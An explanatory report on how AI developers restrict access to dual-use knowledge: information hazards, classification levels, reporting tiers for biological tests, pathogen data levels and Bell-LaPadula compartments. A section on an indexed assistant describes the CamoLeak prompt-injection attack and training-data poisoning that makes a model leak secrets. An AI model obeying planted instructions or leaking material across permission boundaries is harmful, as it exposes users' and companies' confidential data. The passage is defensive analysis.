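# Tiered Access to Dual-Use Technical Knowledge at AI Developers

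## What AI developers keep back, and why it is hard to contain

Under tiered access, an organisation sorts possible readers of sensitive knowledge into groups and decides what each group may see. A tier is a group and the material open to it. A company might let its own research staff read a full study, send a shorter version to a government agency and a few outside specialists, and publish a summary. Defence ministries and nuclear laboratories have worked this way for decades. Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now do something similar with some of what their researchers learn.

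Restricting who can read a study is at odds with the norms of AI research. Researchers expect one another to present results at conferences and to post the accompanying software for anyone to download. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* examines this custom through Shevlane's 42 interviews with members of the research community. Once a paper is published, others can use its ideas, and its authors can demand only a citation. Shevlane borrows the term "knowledge-control regime" for any arrangement that assigns rights and duties over knowledge, such as military classification or patents. Open publication is also such a regime, so a developer that limits a study's readership is replacing one set of rules with another. Shevlane found that attempts to do this met resistance from researchers and their institutions.

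Developers try to contain this knowledge because much of it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a programmer repairing a flaw in a web server and an intruder exploiting it need largely the same precise description of the flaw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual name for this danger, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

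Three of Bostrom's subtypes of information hazard recur in discussions of AI. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a competent team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent piece of knowledge that is already public, because an adversary with many options gains from learning which ones experts fear. Clumsy secrecy can also create an attention hazard, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

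### The material at issue

Training methods are the knowledge most closely tied to a developer's business. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on internal data and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential passages, took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, arguing that the details could speed up other AI developers.

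Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. These tests are based on threat models, which describe who might do harm and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends that developers share a fully specified threat model only with trusted contacts, and that they keep the gravest ones mostly private even from those contacts. The brief is stricter about hazardous datasets. It recommends keeping private the specific data that makes a model better at a biological test, though a developer may wish to announce what it has left out of training, such as virology.

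Developers also keep back details of their safeguards. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, is useful both to the engineers who must block it and to anyone who wants the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of the information its scheme covers, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.

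Software flaws are the most numerous items that AI developers keep back. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source programs for security holes, and by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects. To the company's knowledge, the maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12 percent. Some of the reports may be false alarms, because 3,225 of them went to maintainers without an outside check. The list of unrepaired flaws would still help an attacker, and Anthropic withholds the details of each one until an agreed disclosure period ends.

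Scientific results with security consequences are harder to classify, because results in the same subject may need opposite treatment. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. When OpenAI and Anthropic later found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

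### Preventing harm and protecting an advantage

A developer may keep a document back because its contents could help someone do damage or help a rival catch up. Bostrom's typology separates these risks. An enemy hazard is the risk that an adversary grows stronger by learning something, and a competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor does, with the loss of intellectual property as a special case. Both are information hazards under the general definition, so when a company uses that term to explain why it withheld something, readers have reason to ask whether the public or only the firm could be harmed.

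Asking a developer why it withheld something may not settle whether the motive was commercial or safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's study in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. Both reasons can be true, because if rapid progress is dangerous, details that help a rival also endanger the public. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published version which reason would have been enough on its own.

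The overlap extends beyond Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum cites both misuse risks and proprietary concerns as grounds for keeping biological training data private, and it puts in-depth evaluation methods in a restricted group because they may be too sensitive or proprietary to release.

Concern about harm and concern about competition lead to different choices about who may read restricted material and how long it stays restricted. A company worried only about harm would want a competitor's safety team to hear of a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, while one worried only about its lead would tell the competitor last. The Forum counts other AI developers among the trusted networks that may receive restricted material. The case for hiding a software flaw weakens once users have installed the fix, whereas a trade secret keeps its value until a rival has the same idea. Rules about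 who may read material, and for how long it stays restricted, are therefore better evidence of a developer's reasons than the label "sensitive".

### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest treatment of training know-how as something to protect. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or another desirable feature. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. It excludes computing power, raw datasets, finished models and general knowledge that is public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

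RAND sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Pretraining and training-time insights change how developers design a model's architecture, clean its data, and balance its size against the amount of training text. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model run faster or answer better, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision or connecting it to software tools. In RAND's view, insights from the two later stages may deserve particular care because a small team can use them to improve a model that anyone may download, without paying for a full training run.

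Six properties of an insight matter for security. Size, access, medium and observability determine how easily it leaks. Transferability and shelf life affect its value to whoever obtains it, and therefore how much protection is justified.

| Property | Question | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | How much information does the insight contain? | One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode; a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is much harder to carry off. |
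| Access | How many staff need it to do their jobs? | Each additional reader is another possible source of a leak. |
| Medium | Does it exist as code, documents, slides, model weights or memory? | The medium determines which methods of theft can work. |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from how the product behaves? | Rivals can notice some insights from outside, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. |
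| Transferability | Does it work on other models, hardware and tasks? | A general technique tempts more thieves than a niche one. |
| Shelf life | How long until it is obsolete or someone else finds it? | The advantage may last weeks or years. |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong relation between an insight's value and its size, so a valuable insight can be easy to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Participants in their expert workshop said that an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Guarding a few conspicuous assets is therefore a poor strategy, since a brief remark may give away more of value than a large archive would.

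The value of keeping methods secret depends on how much they contribute to progress. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year, which RAND rounds to threefold. Developers have meanwhile increased the computing power they use for training about fivefold a year. Together, these raise effective computing power around fifteenfold a year. On those averages, a rival that acquired one year's worth of methods would gain as much as it would from tripling its hardware.

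RAND illustrates this with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget for training, at least partly because of better algorithms. The budget comparison can mislead because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the computing for V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

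### A file on a server and a method in people's heads

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, stored as a file. They are valuable and dangerous to lose, but they are easy to identify, so a developer can keep the file on a few servers and monitor every connection to them. The second of the five security levels in RAND's earlier study of weight security, from 2024, already required weights to stay on servers and never reach a laptop, which removes a whole class of attacks.

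No such rule is available for a training method. A recipe for training a model cheaply exists as code in a repository and on engineers' machines, in design documents, chat messages and slides for management, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. A thief can copy the code, steal a document or draw an engineer into conversation, and a defence against one of these does not stop the others. Some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Bostrom mentions that a developer can also obtain insights without a break-in, by hiring a rival's employees. For these reasons Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation of insights extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

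Twenty specialists in AI research and several branches of security rated human routes to theft as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from amateurs to leading states. Their ratings are informed judgement and are not based on a count of actual thefts. They are consistent with the fact that part of any method is tacit knowledge, meaning what practitioners know how to do but haven't written down, which controls on files cannot protect.

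Stealing weights and stealing an insight also benefit a thief differently. Weights provide a working system that the thief can immediately run or modify without further research, while an insight provides nothing to run but can be applied to every model the thief builds afterward. RAND argues that if an outsider had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication, the gain would have compounded through each later generation of that outsider's models. Using a stolen method requires computing power, data and engineers, though a thief without them could still sell it to someone better equipped. A person who can examine the weights may also be able to work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

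Documents are harder to contain than some other files, but easier to contain than what people remember. A developer can label a document, store it in one place and keep a list of its readers, but each reader may copy it and will remember some of it.

### Basic terms

The vocabulary for such controls comes from military secrecy and from the nuclear weapons programmes of the Second World War and after, which had to employ thousands of people while letting few of them see the whole design. An organisation gives a document a sensitivity level according to the harm its disclosure could do. A person's clearance is the highest level they are approved to read. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may read a document only if their work requires it. A compartment is a named body of information with its own list of authorised readers. An engineer who cleans training data could therefore hold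 the company's highest clearance and still have no right to open a file on unrepaired software flaws, because the job does not require it and the engineer is not on that compartment's list.

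## Deciding how sensitive a piece of knowledge is

To give a document a sensitivity level, someone reads it, compares its contents with a written standard, and attaches a label that indicates how later holders should handle it. The United States government publishes its standard, along with yearly inspections of how well officials apply it. The schemes since proposed for AI research also use labels but differ over what to label and what to do when in doubt.

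### Levels, guides and compilations

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the American rules for classifying information. An official marks information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The order does not quantify these degrees of damage, but the official must be able to identify or describe the damage they expect. When in significant doubt, they must choose the lower of two levels, or leave the information unclassified if the doubt is about whether to classify it at all.

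The order also limits what officials may classify and for how long. The information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons, cryptology or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Officials may not classify something to hide a crime, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They must set a date when the classification ends, by default after 10 years and, with narrow exceptions, after no more than 25. The order doesn't apply these limits to a private company sorting its own findings. A company may keep a training method secret indefinitely, solely to keep it from competitors.

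Few officials are allowed to make original classification decisions. Other people with clearances apply existing decisions to new documents, which the rules call derivative classification. *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (Price, 2017) reports 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones in fiscal year 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original. People making derivative decisions rely on classification guides, in which an official lists each element of a programme with its level, the reason for it and the date it lapses. An engineer writing up a missile test might look up "maximum range", find that it is Secret, and mark that paragraph Secret. Guides keep labels consistent, but they also spread any mistakes they contain. A writer who draws on several sources must apply the longest secrecy period among them, so secrecy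 periods tend to lengthen as people copy material into new documents.

The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their explosive material is "restricted data" from the moment someone produces it until officials decide to release it. Such information is often called "born secret". The government reads the rule as covering even private citizens who have never seen an official file. In 1979 it used the rule to obtain a court order against the magazine *The Progressive*, which planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had worked largely from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeal court ruled on the principle.

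Treating a discovery as secret from the moment it is made protects it before anyone has had time to discuss it, but lawmakers have to define the category in advance. In 1946 they could name what they feared, whereas an AI developer often learns which of a model's abilities are dangerous only by testing it.

The *Progressive* article also illustrates classification by compilation. Under the White House order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone, and that connection meets the standard for classification. Similarly, an AI company's job adverts, conference slides and supplier contracts may each be harmless, but someone who reads them together might work out which of several published training methods the company has found to work. Whoever decides how sensitive the slides are therefore needs to know what else is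 already public.

### Three reporting tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers for biological safety evaluations in March 2025 as its member companies' preliminary thinking. The American rules rank information by expected damage, while the Forum divides an evaluation report into 18 kinds of content and chooses readers for each. Unlike the American rules, the Forum favors restriction when in doubt, recommending wider sharing only when there is high confidence that sharing will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

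| Part of the report | Usual readers | Does the result change this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research question | Public | No, but it should not give away a hazardous threat model |
| Scientific domain | Public | Not formally, though a group may hide the sub-field |
| Methods in outline | Public | No |
| Methods of public benchmarks | Public | No |
| Participants' expertise | Public | Not formally, though a group may give less detail |
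| Models tested | Public | Yes: withhold a name that would point attackers to a weak model |
| Example tasks | Public | Yes: hazardous examples go to restricted readers |
| Method of analysis | Public | Yes: details that specify dangerous abilities go to trusted networks |
| Main findings | Public | Yes: hold back a finding that confirms a specific new threat |
| Results on public benchmarks | Public | No |
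| Limitations | Public | No |
| Full threat models | Trusted networks | Yes: the gravest stay mostly private |
| Methods in depth | Trusted networks | No |
| Detailed interpretation | Trusted networks | Yes: a general version may be public |
| Model enhancements | Trusted networks | Yes: a general version may be public |
| Specific model vulnerabilities | Private | Yes: wider sharing may follow a fix or a set period |
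| Training data | Private | No, though a developer may announce what it left out |
| Private test datasets | Private | Not formally, though sharing with trusted networks may help |

Trusted networks include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. "Private" information can still be shared with a few outside readers, such as an evaluator or a national security body that needs it to make a decision.

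Experts disagreed most openly about model enhancements, the extra tools or training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Many wanted developers to publish them, because a low score means little if readers can't tell how hard the testers tried. Others feared that the details would show attackers how to get more from the model. The Forum found too little agreement to recommend publication and suggested that developers might instead disclose the hours spent or the general kind of tool. Its scheme also has no rule for compilations, so several entries that are each judged harmless could still reveal something sensitive together.

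### Sorting an invented report

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model helps people with little laboratory training plan work in a hazardous area of biology. Half the volunteers use the model, half use web search, and specialists grade the plans. The volunteers with the model do no better than the others.

Most of this report can be public: the question, the general field, the design of the trial, the volunteers' training, the model's name, a harmless sample task, the scoring method, the headline result and the limitations. Trusted readers also receive the full threat model, the complete tasks with their grading instructions, performance at each step, and the tools testers gave the model. The developer keeps private its training data, its unpublished question set and an input that testers found can get past the model's refusals. Some of the experts consulted by the Forum would publish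 more than usual here, because outsiders need evidence to check the report's claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

A year later the developer repeats the trial with a stronger model. The volunteers with the model do much better this time, and the result crosses the company's preset danger threshold. Under the Forum's guidelines the developer may now cut the public findings to little more than an overall risk level, and describe the sub-field and the volunteers more vaguely. The sample task and the revealing parts of the analysis now go only to trusted readers. The developer may move the step-by-step breakdown from trusted readers to the private tier, and the threat model too if the possible harm is very large. If the model is already on sale, the developer should still name it so that outside security experts can help, but it leaves the name out if the model is unreleased and has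 an exploitable weakness that would significantly raise the risk. The input that defeats the model's refusals stays private until the developer has fixed the flaw or a preset time has passed (the Forum's example is 12 months).

The question, the outline of the method and the limitations stay public throughout. The developer has already published the sub-field and a sample task from the same test in the first report, and can't take them back when the second result makes them sensitive. A careful sorter would therefore consider what each entry would reveal if a later model did well on the test, even when the present model does badly.

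### Labels for projects, releases and data

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a small AI company, covered only knowledge that could speed up the development of very capable AI. Staff marked whole projects as secret (open only to people on a written list), private (open to named groups) or public. Labelling projects was easier than tracking individual ideas, but Conjecture accepted that this would make more things secret than necessary. The policy also covered an attention hazard, the news that the company was using an already published training technique.

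Conjecture justified small lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is about 74 percent (0.99^30). It falls to 21 percent if each person's chance is 95 percent, and to 4 percent if it is 90 percent. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that people leak independently and are equally reliable.

Starting a secret project at Conjecture was much easier than reducing its secrecy later. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the default was to agree. Moving a project from secret to private required the consent of every member and of a company coordinator. Making a private project public required the consent of every member and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

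Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder for the evidence behind safety claims. Its four rungs are full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Under delayed release, researchers announce at once that something exists and why they are withholding it, then publish when the risk has fallen. Delayed release concerns timing more than readership, so researchers could sensibly give vetted outsiders access in the meantime. The ladder separates evidence that a claim is true from instructions for building what the claim describes. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing routes secret.

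In a February 2026 *Science* policy forum article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, biologists proposed grading data by what an AI model could learn from it. The scheme focuses narrowly on new virus data, especially data that link a virus's genes to how it behaves, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines the scheme's five levels and suggests controls for each.

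| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Suggested access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything outside the levels below, which covers most biology | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access with activity logs |
| 2 | How viruses with animal-pandemic potential persist, evade detection and cross between species | Confirmed identity and a hardware key |
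| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential human-pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Screening beforehand and the closest monitoring |

Researchers run their programs inside the secure environments and take away only results that someone has checked. The evidence for treating virus data as special comes from two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on virus tasks when their developers left such data out of training. Further training on viruses that infect humans then improved Evo 2's predictions about them. These experiments support restricting some virus data, but they don't show that the levels are in the right order. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its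 genetic sequence, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, some level 1 data could be as useful to an attacker as level 3 data.

Bloomfield and colleagues also criticise American research rules that have scientists judge whether a danger is "reasonably anticipated", because people apply such wording inconsistently. Their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase, but they would have an independent board replace it with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. This would make the scheme more like a classification guide.

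### The dispute over middle tiers

All these schemes depend on a category between secret and public, which American science policy has long distrusted. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military advantage from open university research. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982, the Corson report), a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson found that open scientific exchange accounted for very little of the harmful transfer of technology. The panel favoured staying ahead through achievement over relying on secrecy. It wanted almost all university research to be unrestricted and the dangerous remainder to be classified.

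The Corson panel left a narrow grey area for lighter controls. Research belonged there only if its field was moving quickly into practical use and the research itself had direct military applications or revealed dual-use production techniques, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term gain, and was unavailable from countries with weaker controls. National Security Decision Directive 189, issued under President Reagan in 1985, omitted the grey area. It said that federally funded fundamental research should be controlled through classification when national security required control, and it ruled out other restrictions unless a statute imposed them.

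The argument for having only two categories is partly that anything in between is vague. A classified document has a responsible official, an end date and a route of appeal, while a document merely called "sensitive" may have none of these. Later experience gives this argument some support. In 2010 the government created a common category, Controlled Unclassified Information, for material that needs protection but is not classified. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), only about half of federal agencies had completed and implemented their policies for it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish securing the relevant computer systems at the end of 2029, eight years after the deadline. Conjecture also advised its staff to use its private category sparingly, because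 public and secret were clearer.

Tiered access in biology also faces practical objections. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends a middle category of content for verified scientists under institutional oversight. It also warns that people may share credentials or fake an identity, that institutions differ in how well they monitor, and that verifying someone's identity does not establish their intent. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports a more basic doubt, that withholding pathogen data may not prevent dangerous abilities because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data. The World Health Organization stresses that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect and fight epidemics. The Virginia academic, who had praised the graded scheme, asked in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*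 (2026) how the scheme would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, though someone would still have to recognise the outbreak and act quickly.

Supporters of middle tiers reply that governments will restrict some of this material anyway, and that rules written in advance will do less damage than rules improvised after a scare. Bloomfield and colleagues make this argument for data, and would leave most biology at level 0. Another argument for middle tiers is that American classification rules leave a gap. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the 1985 directive excluded proprietary research from its definition of fundamental research. An AI company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model therefore cannot simply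 have it classified under the ordinary rules. If its only options were to publish the flaw or tell nobody, it would either help attackers or leave defenders uninformed. The government faced a similar gap in 2012 with two unclassified papers on H5N1 bird flu.

The case for a middle tier is strongest when identifiable people can act on the information and secrecy is needed only temporarily, as with a flaw that a vendor can repair. It is weaker for general knowledge that thousands of scientists might use for decades, because the organisation must keep judging their intentions.

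### Evidence of over-classification

Over-classification means giving information a higher level than its contents justify. Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office, lists it among the system's longstanding problems. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) also names it as a priority. Its extent is much harder to establish. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that changes in the number of new secrets each year do not show whether the classification decisions were right. Government employees brought hundreds of challenges to classification in 2017, so people with access to the documents often disagreed with the labels.

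Inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024 and found errors in 34 percent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure doesn't measure over-classification. The classification guides are more concerning, since eight of the nine that inspectors reviewed broke at least one requirement, and three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user. Another agency's guide met the requirements, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

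Appeals offer more direct evidence, though from an unusual sample. A panel drawn from several agencies reviewed 33 documents that year after people had requested their release. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. People had chosen to contest these documents, and some were decades old, including files on American involvement in Laos in 1961. A file could have been classified correctly at first and stopped needing that level of secrecy long before the panel reviewed it. The panel decided 14 appeals and closed 44 others on procedural grounds, while 34 new ones arrived and about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace, the backlog would take about 50 years to clear.

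Even a system that tells officials to choose the lower level when in doubt therefore accumulates secrets that they have no time to review. An AI developer that tells staff to choose the higher level should expect the same problem sooner, unless each label expires on a set date. Better tools may help staff apply guides. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has turned its guide into a searchable online portal for staff, and the Public Interest Declassification Board heard that researchers are testing AI on real records to find models that could help review records before release.

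### Who decides inside a developer

At Conjecture, the project leader and an "infohazard coordinator" assigned the label together. The coordinator was the company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Someone who can see every project can notice when two harmless ones become sensitive together. But he also made the final decision in disputes over adding readers and judged whether a leak had been deliberate. The policy provided a deputy for cases where he himself was under suspicion.

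Anthropic, a much larger developer, itself chose what to cut from METR's study. The evidence here is less detailed, but it points to the same concentration of power.

Navaie would put each restriction before a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would record who might misuse the material, how likely and severe the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it, which rung of the ladder applies, and when to review the decision. A missing item is grounds for refusing the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy must justify it. The members sign a public log that describes the restriction without revealing the material. Anyone may object, and at least half of the committee that hears the objection must be new. In a company, the internal safety team may replace the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but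 claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk still need a named external reviewer. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers and found good agreement between raters, but did not test the committee.

Independent review can also be slow. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health that control access to human genetic data sometimes take months, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to make decisions on pathogen data, with guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. Its decisions could bind every laboratory under its authority, whereas one developer's sensitivity label does not bind another company that reaches the same result and judges it harmless.

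The US government has begun to make one such judgement about AI models rather than documents. A June 2026 order sets up a classified process for measuring how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides which models cross the threshold (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily. They give the government access to those models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Outside researchers cannot check where the agency sets the threshold because the process is classified.

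## Deciding who may read it: clearance, need-to-know and compartments

Once a document has a label, a computer can check the label against the clearance of anyone who tries to open the file. The usual rule for this check comes from research for the American military in the early 1970s. Bell and LaPadula (1973) reported the first results of a mathematical model of a secure computer in *Secure Computer Systems*, and later developed what is now called the Bell-LaPadula model.

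The Bell–LaPadula model labels people as well as documents. Each label consists of a sensitivity level and a set of compartments, which may be empty. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its set contains every compartment in the other's. A person may read a document only if their label dominates the document's. They may write to a file, chat channel or mailing list only if its label dominates theirs.

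The write rule stops secrets from leaking through copying. Without it, someone who had opened a secret file could paste its contents into a public one, and so could a malicious program running under that person's account. Oddly, the rule also lets a junior employee add to a file they are not allowed to read.

A hypothetical developer has three levels (Internal, Restricted and Highly restricted) and two compartments, TRAINING for training methods and FLAWS for unfixed software flaws. Three employees try to open four documents.

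| Document and its label | Training engineer (Highly restricted; TRAINING) | Security manager (Restricted; TRAINING, FLAWS) | Research director (Highly restricted; TRAINING, FLAWS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff handbook (Internal; no compartment) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training recipe (Highly restricted; TRAINING) | Yes | No: level too low | Yes |
| List of flaws (Restricted; FLAWS) | No: not in FLAWS | Yes | Yes |
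| Report using the recipe and the list (Highly restricted; TRAINING, FLAWS) | No: not in FLAWS | No: level too low | Yes |

The engineer has the higher clearance, but the manager belongs to more compartments, so neither label dominates the other. A ranking of staff by seniority could not represent this.

The report in the last row takes the higher of its two sources' levels and the union of their compartments. As a result, neither the engineer nor the manager may read it, although each may read one of its sources. Denning (1976) explained in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* why the combined label must be this one. These labels form a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both. For two documents, that label is (max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂).

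Denning argues that any other choice leads to a contradiction. If a program could write the sum a + b into a file but could not write a there, setting b to zero would put a in the file anyway, so the combined label can't be lower than either source's. It also doesn't need to be higher than the lowest label that dominates both, because if a file may receive both a and b, a program can combine them there without moving any information somewhere new.

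That reasoning does not cover classification by compilation. In a lattice, two Internal documents always combine into an Internal document, no matter how much the combination reveals. A person has to notice the problem and raise the label by hand.

Applied strictly, the write rule would also prevent the research director from emailing the whole company, because the all-staff mailing list is only Internal. The model therefore lets people work at a label below their maximum, so the director can send ordinary email from a session with no access to secret files. The model also exempts certain trusted users from the write rule. A team needs one of these users whenever it summarizes a secret document for colleagues outside the compartment, because comparing labels cannot establish whether the summary reveals the secret.

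Compartments only approximate the need-to-know rule. Members can open every document in the compartment up to their level, including those unrelated to their work. The model's third condition narrows this by requiring the reader to be on the document's own list of permitted users. A company can instead create smaller compartments, but each new one doubles the number of possible labels. With three levels, two compartments make 12 labels (3 × 2²) and ten make 3,072.

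### An assistant that has indexed everything

Suppose the same developer gives its staff an AI assistant that has indexed all its code, documents and messages. When someone asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. Under Denning's rule, the answer carries the combined label of all those passages.

If the training engineer asks why a product release is late, the assistant might find the list of flaws and reply that the company is waiting for a repair to a particular library. The engineer has then learned something from the FLAWS compartment without opening a file in it, because the server that stores the list checked the permissions of the assistant's account rather than the engineer's.

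Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn in RAND's study of algorithmic insights that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's software may show compartmented material to people who have no right to see it, because the assistant has wider permissions than any individual user. Security staff at leading AI companies told RAND that they were increasingly worried about this. Such leaks can be accidental or the result of an attack. In CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration, security researchers planted instructions that made GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and access keys from other people's private repositories.

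The remedy is to run each search with the permissions of the person asking, so that passages they may not read never reach the model. Checking the finished answer for secret words is a weaker defence, because an answer can reveal a secret without quoting it. Denning identified this problem in ordinary programs. In her example, a program sets b to zero if a is zero and otherwise leaves b alone. If b started at some other value, anyone who looks at it afterwards learns whether a was zero, even though the program never copied a. An assistant could likewise read the list of flaws and advise the engineer to avoid a certain library, and an attentive reader could guess why.

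Limiting the search does not help if the developer has also trained the assistant's model on the documents, because what the model has learned is then available to every user. Under the lattice rule, everything the model writes carries the combined label of its training data, so only people cleared for all of that data could use the model. One solution is to train a separate model for each compartment. RAND recommends that developers review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the insights.

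The label also has to stay with an answer after the assistant gives it. The research director is allowed to receive an answer that draws on both compartments, but pasting it into a channel for the TRAINING group would cause the same leak by another route.

Searching with the user's permissions also gives little protection if those permissions are too broad. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he had also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If his account already had access to those documents, a permission check would not have blocked the search. Such tools make excessive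 access easier to exploit because an employee no longer has to know where to look.

### RAND's study of compartments

RAND makes compartments the central principle of its advice on protecting insights. It consulted 20 experts in and around a two-day workshop in May 2025, half of them remotely and in their own time. The experts rated how feasible each method of theft would be for each class of attacker, and how well various defences would work. RAND compared the two sets of ratings to find where protection looked too weak or too strong, and interviewed eight experts about their reasoning.

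The resulting catalogue contains 44 attack methods, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. Five of the six additions are ways to get information short enough to overhear or remember: looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, drawing facts out of an employee in conversation, and learning from former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

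The experts consistently treated human sources as the top concern. These include people whom an adversary has bribed, blackmailed or planted as job candidates, and loyal employees who say too much at a conference. Former employees may not recognise that something they remember is a company secret. A compartment limits how much each of these people knows, though it can't stop them from talking.

RAND lets companies decide where to draw the boundaries between compartments. Its examples include separating new model designs from techniques for processing training data, and separating general techniques from those specific to a dangerous ability. Either way, the aim is to prevent anyone who breaks into one compartment, and most people who work there, from reconstructing everything the company knows.

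### One request at five levels of protection

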